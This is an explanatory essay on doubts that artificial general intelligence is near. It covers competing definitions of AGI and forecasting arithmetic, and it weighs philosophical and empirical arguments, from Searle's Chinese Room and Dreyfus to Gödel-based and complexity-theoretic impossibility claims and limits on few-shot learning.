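# Doubts that artificial general intelligence is near, and how changing definitions of machine intelligence affect the forecasts

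## What is being forecast and what the doubters deny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Researchers have argued about when it will arrive, and whether it can, since the field began in the 1950s. Some now expect it within a few years or think it is already here. Others expect it to take decades, and a few think it will never come. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same term to mean different things.

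### Models, benchmarks and timelines

Most of the current debate is about large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings are adjusted by a computer during training. In the first phase of training, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the settings slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the network to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.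 An agent is a model combined with software that connects it to tools, so that it can run a program or use a website and act on the results.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The simplest kind is an exam scored as a percentage. In a more elaborate kind, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people take on each task and uses that time as the task's difficulty, so it can report a model's result as an amount of human working time.

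A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Giving probabilities for several dates is better than naming a single year because it shows how sure the forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster, Ana, puts the chance of AGI at 10 percent by the end of 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2060, with the last 20 percent left for later dates and for never. Her median is 2040, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. She can consistently say that AGI is probably more than a decade away and that it has a 10 percent chance of arriving within about four years. If 2030 ends without AGI, she has to remove the 10 percent she had placed on the years up to then. Her chance for 2040 becomes 40 out of the remaining 90, or about 44 percent, and her median moves to about 2043 if she spreads the probability between 2040 and 2060 evenly. A forecaster whose date moves later has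 therefore not necessarily reasoned badly. Someone who gives "never" more than half the probability has no median year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers for three such pairs of year and probability and fitted a curve to each person's answers.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The best models now do expert work in several fields. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude models. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians reported the next day that it had passed those checks, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues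 gave even odds that AI would solve a problem of this rank within 27 years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of other open problems in recent months. The longest tasks that leading models can finish in METR's tests take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,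 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, as reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

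### What counts as AGI

OpenAI president Greg Brockman personally believes his company has already reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Whether he is right depends heavily on the definition of AGI, and there are at least five families of definitions.

Economic definitions measure AGI by paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." The phrase leaves open which work counts and how much of it makes "most". Much paid work is physical, so on a literal reading the definition seems to cover robots as well as software.

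Surveys of researchers ask instead about tasks and occupations. They usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues say exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. The two definitions describe nearly the same event, but respondents expected FAOL about seventy years later than HLMI.

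An easier definition of HLMI is also in use, and the two get confused. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an earlier survey of experts, asked about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) started from that wording and deliberately made it more demanding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, attaches the older, easier wording to the results of the newer survey, whose median was 2047. A reader who took 2047 as the date for machines about as good as a typical worker would think AI researchers far more doubtful than they were. The RAND review also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instructions had ruled out.

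A third family of definitions is based on separate mental abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, drawn from an established theory of human cognition. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this scale and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Scoring each ability separately shows where a system falls short, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts toward the total.

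François Chollet, a computer scientist who designs tests of machine intelligence, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system starts with and how much practice it gets. He thinks skill at any list of tasks is the wrong thing to measure. By his definition, a program that needed a million games to master chess would rate below a child who learned to play decently in a few dozen, even if the program won every match between them.

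Other definitions require a mind. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally understand and have other mental states, rather than just being a useful tool for studying them. Some people also require conscious experience. A machine could meet every economic and occupational definition without meeting these, and no benchmark score would settle whether it met them, because benchmarks measure only performance. These definitions are therefore poorly suited to forecasting, whatever their philosophical merits.

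### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people can share a definition of AGI and still forecast different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, a capability exists in some system, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of widely used products and ways of working. In the third, society begins to change, with measurable effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage, while economists mostly forecast the third.

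The computer scientist's forecast of "AGI by 2030" and the economist's forecast of "no large labor effect until 2045" can both be true. In 2030, a laboratory could have a system that meets OpenAI's definition in internal trials. Legal limits, security worries and running costs might restrict it to a small group of customers until 2034. Hospitals, insurers and building firms might then need another decade to reorganize their work around it, so employment figures would not move noticeably until 2045.

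Delays of this length have happened before. Electric power raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads faster than wiring, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The user count is weaker evidence than it looks, since trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a business around one. Still, a forecaster who expects fifteen years between the laboratory and the labor market should explain what holds employers back, especially under the HLMI definition, which stipulates that the machines are cheaper than human workers.

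The reconciliation also fails under some definitions. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI forecasting, introduced "transformative AI" for systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If "AGI by 2030" means transformative AI by 2030, the economist who expects no large effect on labor before 2045 is contradicting that forecast.

### Four different doubts

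People who doubt that AGI is near make at least four separate claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The boldest claim is that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a property of a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings, and that no adequate mathematical model of such a system could run on a computer. On this view, the probability of AGI arriving is zero in every year. New AI achievements do not directly refute the claim, because its defenders can accept each one and still deny that they will ever lead to general intelligence. But if its defenders accept an economic definition of AGI, machines could prove them wrong by meeting that definition without modeling the brain.

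A more common position is that AGI is possible but that present methods will not get there. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers organization that itself thinks AGI could come by 2030, names Chollet as a researcher who considers the current approach fatally flawed and in need of new ideas. This claim doesn't imply a date, since researchers might find those ideas next year or in thirty years. Present methods also keep changing as developers add to them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, so a critic who meant only next-word prediction may have been right about that method but not about the systems of 2026. The claim can be tested only if the critic says which additions would count as a new idea.

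Others accept that current methods will lead to AGI but think it will take a long time. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AI still lacked several abilities that the economy depends on, and that a shortage of computing power would stop it from rapidly automating its own improvement. This doubt is the easiest to check against evidence, because it concerns the rate of progress and each year brings new measurements. It is also less comforting than it may sound, since many of those who dismiss the idea of AGI in the next few years still expect it within a couple of decades, as 80,000 Hours observes.

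The last objection is that the term is too vague to forecast. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler comes close to this in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), where he writes that nobody could ever agree on a definition and that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman, in the briefing that prompted the column, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." The term is harder to pin down because people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. But if nobody can say what AGI is, nobody can show that it is impossible or far away either. Vagueness also doesn't explain the whole dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different timelines even when they use the same definition. A forecaster can avoid much of the vagueness by asking instead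 about something an observer could check, such as whether machines can do every task of a named occupation more cheaply than the people now in it. The answer is then about that occupation, and people can still dispute how much it tells us about general intelligence.

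## Arguments from understanding, love and ignorance of the mind

Most philosophical arguments against machine intelligence rest on the claim that no machine could ever do or feel some particular thing that people can. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) collected the examples in use at the time in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Critics held that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humor, fall in love, make someone fall in love with it, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new.

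Turing had no separate reply about love, but he made two points that cover the whole list. First, the critics seldom offered reasons. They had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for a narrow purpose, and concluded that machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Second, he thought many of the objections were really about consciousness. If someone describes a method by which a machine could be kind or funny, the critic tends to answer that a mere method isn't the real thing, and by that standard nothing the machine does can count as an answer.

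These replies weaken the critics' evidence without supplying any for the other side, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Engineers have since built machines that can do several of the things on the list. Networks learn from experience during training, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic announced in November 2026, found with its Claude models, is something really new by any ordinary standard. Understanding and love are harder to settle, because people disagree about whether acting as if one understands or loves would be enough.

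### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument that performance is not enough to show understanding. Searle was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man gets a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader will answer no, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give similar answers, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories.

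Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass in Chinese writing, including a story and some questions about it, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes symbols back. The people outside read these as answers, and the rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument from this case has five steps:

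1. A computer program works on symbols by their form alone, whatever they mean.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand and produce the same answers without understanding them.
3. Running the right program is therefore not enough for understanding.
4. Human brains do produce understanding, through their physical and chemical workings.
5. Anything else that understands must therefore have causal powers equal to the brain's, and a program alone does not supply them.

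Most critics attack the move from step 2 to step 3. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper together do. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would have two systems in his head, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought this absurd, because the supposed Chinese system only follows rules about which squiggle comes after another. By the same reasoning, he argued, the man's stomach would understand things too, since it also processes information at some level of description.

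Searle's answer is not conclusive, because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, no process he carries out can understand it either. A clerk who works through a chess program by hand may not know he is playing chess, yet his moves can beat a strong player. Searle could reply that understanding, unlike playing chess well, takes more than producing the right output. His critics would then have to explain why the right organization behind the answers amounts to understanding, which he thinks they merely assume.

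In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection to things. Searle responded by imagining himself in a room where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs. He doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He responded similarly to the idea of a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, comparing it to a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes.

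Searle's Chinese Room argument does not limit what a machine can do. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He agrees that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range, we could not resist attributing a mind to it until we learned how it worked. He also thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines. A reader who accepts every step of the argument could still expect computers to do every job in the economy by 2030. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, nevertheless draws on the Chinese Room, among other arguments, to conclude that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. The Chinese Room supports that conclusion only if AGI requires understanding in Searle's sense.

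### Know-how and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom the RAND Corporation hired as a consultant in 1964, made an argument that does concern performance. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) restates and defends it. The argument is that much human knowledge is know-how that people can't put into words. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar left, and at twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve with four times the radius. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not make anyone ride better. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart found the same thing in experts. Beginners follow explicit rules, but skilled people stop relying on them, and an expert who tries to state the rules usually falls back to a lower level of skill. This was a serious problem for the expert systems of the time, which programmers built from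 rules that experts stated.

Dreyfus thought that know-how depends on having a body, a childhood and a culture. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he held that people understand what a hammer is because they grew up handling tools among people who used them.

Neural networks weakened the argument because they learn from examples, so nobody has to state rules for them. Fjelland grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handled tacit knowledge. But he thinks it did so only in an idealized world of numbers, and that human-like intelligence requires being in the human world. His example is causation. Around 1850, London households whose water company drew from a polluted part of the Thames had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000, against 37 for a rival company's customers. In Fjelland's telling, the physician John Snow suspected the water, sealed a pump,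 and the epidemic ended. The figures showed a correlation, but Fjelland argues that establishing the cause took an intervention, which computers can't make.

That premise is false for today's agents, which run a program, read the error, change a line and run it again to see what happens. Fjelland's conversational evidence is also out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had repeatedly won a yearly contest for humanlike conversation, a question about shaking hands. It called the question dumb, and when he asked why, it eventually replied, "Why do I exist?" Mitsuku relied on handwritten scripts, so its failure was weak evidence about systems that learn.

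Fjelland takes a better example from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats a roomful of terrified patients, and all of them get worse. Then we learn that the office is in Buchenwald. That fact explains the patients better than any amount of brain chemistry could, and Fjelland concludes that we understand other people by sharing a world with them. Yet almost none of his readers has been in a concentration camp, and they learned the decisive fact from a sentence of text. He could answer that the sentence explains the patients only to readers who have felt fear themselves. The dispute would then be about whether a system without such experience can get meaning from words and other data.

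Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think a machine could be intelligent without a body. They argue that intelligence requires grounding, a way of giving symbols meanings that agree with something outside the system. A body provides grounding, but they think an agent acting in a purely digital environment could have it too. They define intelligence by motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. A follower of Dreyfus would object that this definition leaves out bodily skill. Turing had made a point similar to Ma and Narayanan's, citing Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, whose education showed that a pupil can learn as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

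*The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) answers the objection differently. It proposes that embeddings, the lists of numbers with which networks represent words and objects, preserve enough of the relations among things to give a program a world to act in. Fjelland would probably say that this is the same idealized world he criticized. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers replies more directly that developers already train some models on images and others to control bodies. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) says one approach brings new AI much closer to the embodied view of the mind that skeptics such as Dreyfus favored, but adds that it is too early to judge the robots.

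Dreyfus's argument matters to forecasts because a machine without know-how would fail at observable tasks. How much it matters depends on the definition of AGI. A lack of bodily skill would delay AGI if the definition includes a plumber's work, but may not matter at all if the definition covers only what people do at a computer.

### Love

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot Eliza, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that human judgment and wisdom are different in kind from calculation. Fjelland summarizes his position as the view that computers cannot and should not replace human reason. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made love central to *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book shaped by his treatment for cancer. He expected machines to take over routine work and people to keep the work that depends on compassion,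 and he considered love one of the obstacles to getting from the AI of that time to AGI.

The argument is strongest when applied to a particular job. A good hospice nurse notices that a patient has gone quiet, stays past the end of her shift, and knows when to stop urging him to eat. She does these things because he matters to her. A machine can't grieve or die, so it has nothing at stake and its concern is only an imitation. The imitation will fail in situations that nobody foresaw, where real concern would have guided the nurse. The patient also wants somebody to care about him, which even a perfect imitation would not provide.

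This argument combines several abilities that need separate tests. Recognizing and expressing love are skills, and researchers can measure how well a system tells grief from tiredness and finds words that help. Eliciting love is an effect on someone else, and it can require very little of the system. Eliza mostly turned its users' statements into questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Feeling love is an internal state, and neither the skills nor the effect on other people proves that a system has it.

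Economic definitions of AGI require a machine to recognize and express emotion, because nursing, teaching and sales depend on both. They require it to elicit emotion only in work that fails unless the customer becomes attached. Under these definitions, whether the machine feels anything matters only if it cannot imitate feeling well enough without having it, in which case it would be worse at nursing. The survey definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) leaves aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, so it does not count a patient's wish for a person who cares. Only a definition that requires a mind would require the machine to feel love.

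One argument against machine intelligence is that no behavior would prove that a machine understands. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and that in practice we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He imagined a machine that could defend its sonnet under questioning, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and he doubted that Jefferson would call that an easy contrivance. Searle rejected the comparison with other people because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do.

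The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for treating people and machines differently here because consciousness probably depends on more than computation. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and feeling may come from the way a brain predicts and regulates the body's condition, including its heartbeat and metabolism. A computer has no life to maintain, so it may feel nothing however well it performs. If Seth is right, machines of the present kind will never love anyone. But he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and his argument doesn't affect forecasts of capability because it gives no reason to expect an unfeeling system to be worse at mathematics, or even at nursing.

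### Building what nobody understands

Another argument is that nobody can build a machine that thinks because nobody knows how the brain produces thought. Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this way in 2011 against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machines would surpass all human abilities by 2045. The research project AI Impacts summarizes their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argue that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to get the software, engineers need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a brain equivalent created from scratch. In their view, scientists have only begun to understand the brain, so progress would have to speed up enormously to reach a detailed understanding by 2045.

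Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They thought such machines would be "a very long time coming" (quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*), but did not say they were impossible.

The argument assumes that building something requires understanding it. Human brains are a counterexample, because they came from evolution, which involves no understanding. Turing proposed imitating that process. An experimenter would start with a simple "child machine," teach it, and keep whatever changes made it learn better. He hoped this would be quicker than natural selection, since the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause and choose a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. He also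 expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what happened inside the pupil. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) similarly replied to Allen that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand.

Evolution proves that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it. But it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, so it doesn't show that engineers could do the same in a practical amount of time. Trained networks are better evidence because developers have produced them within years. Some do expert mathematics, although their developers didn't first find out how mathematicians think. Developers understand the training procedure and choose the data, but they don't write the parameters that training produces, and they can't fully explain how those parameters generate a proof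 or a translation.

Allen and Greaves are still partly right. Developers who don't know why a system works can't calculate what it still lacks or how long the rest will take. But that uncertainty widens a forecast in both directions. Suppose a forecaster thinks she knows which pieces are missing and puts AGI at 2060, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. She is giving it about one chance in 700 of arriving before 2045, and the same chance of arriving after 2075. If she then admits that she doesn't know what is missing and triples the standard deviation to 15 years, both chances rise to roughly 15 percent. Her median is still 2060, but she now has to take AGI before 2045 seriously. Someone who argues from ignorance to a late date ignores the increased chance of an early one. To justify a later median, Allen and Greaves needed evidence that AI would have to wait for brain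 science, and the success of trained networks is evidence that much of it didn't.

### Models that nobody could ever have

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that this ignorance is permanent. Computers only run mathematical models, and in their view nobody will ever have an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being.

The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But after one win and one loss, a player has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of his money left, a loss of about 5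 percent a round. Nearly every player eventually goes broke, even though the average grows. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a related problem. Its mathematical guarantees assume that the situations a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, but human life keeps producing situations from outside that distribution.

However, a system without a guarantee won't necessarily fail. Brains have no guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains cope with new situations. They also deny that intelligence involves anything nonphysical, so they need another reason why no trained machine could cope as well. They argue that nobody could obtain the right model. To simulate a brain from physics, one would have to specify the initial state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. Anyone is therefore very unlikely to copy a particular brain particle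 by particle, but an economic definition of AGI requires only work of the same quality. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that their earlier book showed only that perfect emulation is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that models will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 was such a sequence. They could reply that mathematics is among the orderly systems that explicit equations capture, and that their argument was always about things like open-ended dialogue. That reply would save the argument, but they would have to concede much of what people had counted as intelligence.

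### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, looked for something closer to a proof. They started from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Take any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence." A consistent F can't prove G, which means that G is true. Lucas and Penrose reasoned, in outline, as follows:

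1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a human mathematician can recognize as true.
2. F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
5. The same holds for every F, so no computer program can match the mathematician.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this for a short list of axioms, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician would accept would be enormously complicated. Nobody has written such a system down, and people sometimes accept contradictions, so nobody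 is in a position to know that it is consistent.

Turing had addressed a version of the argument eleven years before Lucas, using his own theorem about computers. For any machine, there are yes-or-no questions about the behavior of machines that it will answer wrongly or not at all. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all machines at once. The argument still appears in the literature, including in Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), which discusses it alongside the Chinese Room.

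AGI could still be possible even if Penrose were right that the brain uses physical processes no algorithm reproduces, because engineers might one day build a device that uses them too. Few occupations, if any, seem to require a worker to recognize the Gödel sentence of her own mind, so a machine might not need that ability to do human jobs.

### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give a newer proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They use complexity theory, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. They conclude that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning the computing needed grows beyond any practical limit.

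In their setup, an engineer can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than chance would. If B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, the requirement is

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n),

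where n is the size of the problem and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, though not too fast. If 2 of 100 possible responses are human-like, a random guess succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. The low bar strengthens the result, because if even this much is intractable, then matching people must be as well.

The proof connects this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already regard as intractable. The solver receives samples from a distribution and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which is true. If there were a fast method for learning human-like behavior, one could run it on the samples, and whether it beat chance would show whether a good program exists. The method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance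 quickly, which nobody can do, so there can be no such method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this chain. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance may come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but a method for learning human behavior only has to work on human behavior. It could do that and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, so it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If D instead means any such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no learner can learn some patterns that look learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

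Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines already do. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behavior with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, an image collection, and prove that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

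Human behavior has a great deal of structure. Moves in chess games follow the rules of chess, and most sentences are roughly grammatical. Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in preferences for some patterns over others, and these can suit the data. That is probably why convolutional networks are so easy to train on images. A defender of the theorem could look for an unlearnable part of human behavior, perhaps carrying out arbitrary algorithms. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easier once the data include the written steps.

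He doesn't claim to have proved that learning can produce AGI. To repair the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues would need to define "human-like" precisely and prove that human behavior in particular is hard to learn. They would also have to prove that it is hard to learn in situations of the size people actually face, since a result about situations that grow without limit doesn't show this.

### Which arguments can move a date

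Dreyfus's argument and the argument from ignorance bear on when AGI will arrive. Machines may lack bodily skill, or engineers may not know what else is missing, and either problem could delay AGI by years. The argument from love also bears on timing, to the extent that it predicts machines will give worse care. People can test all three arguments as machines attempt the work.

Lucas and Penrose, van Rooij and colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith argue about whether AGI is possible. Giving such an argument some chance of being right lowers the probability of AGI by every date in the same proportion. Suppose Ana's forecast of 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2060 assumed that AGI is possible. If she now gives a 10 percent chance that one of these arguments is right, her figures fall by a tenth, to 9, 45 and 72 percent, and her median moves from 2040 to about 2044. She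 would have to find the arguments much more convincing for her forecast to move by decades.

A machine's behavior could not settle the Chinese Room, Jefferson's demand for felt emotion or Seth's argument about life, because none of them implies that a machine will do anything worse than a person. Ana could accept all three without changing her figures, unless she is forecasting a machine with a mind.

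## Arguments from what present AI systems still do badly

Many people who doubt that AGI is near accept that machines could think, but point to things that current systems can't do. They most often cite learning from few examples, learning on the job, understanding the physical world, working reliably and coming up with original ideas. A missing ability is evidence that AGI is far off only if AGI requires it and it will take a long time to develop. That time is harder to predict if the ability depends on a discovery than if it needs only more data and engineering, which developers can plan.

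Some researchers deny that AGI needs these abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived when models mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). In his view, a model that does many things badly is general but not very intelligent. Gaps in ability matter more under definitions that require a machine to match people.

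### Learning from few examples

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that leading models train on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood, and possibly more than a million times as much. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments.

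*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, an essay since retitled *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), explains why frozen skills might rule out AGI. Its main example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated records of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A 35-year-old professional who had played 16 hours a day since birth would have had 23 years of practice, so even on that impossible schedule the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar's skill was also frozen once training ended. Some top players suspect that its win rate leveled off because the same few opponents played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

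The essay's author thinks that nearly every occupation changes in this way, and that AI companies will never have enough data for many of them. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons. The author put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

The comparison with people may be unfair, since evolution prepared human brains over millions of years and children learn from what they see and touch. Patel replies that evolution can't have stored much knowledge in the human genome, which holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He adds that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they take in far less through their senses.

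Larger models learn more from each example, so developers might hope to close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel argues that this can't work, using a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to many training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

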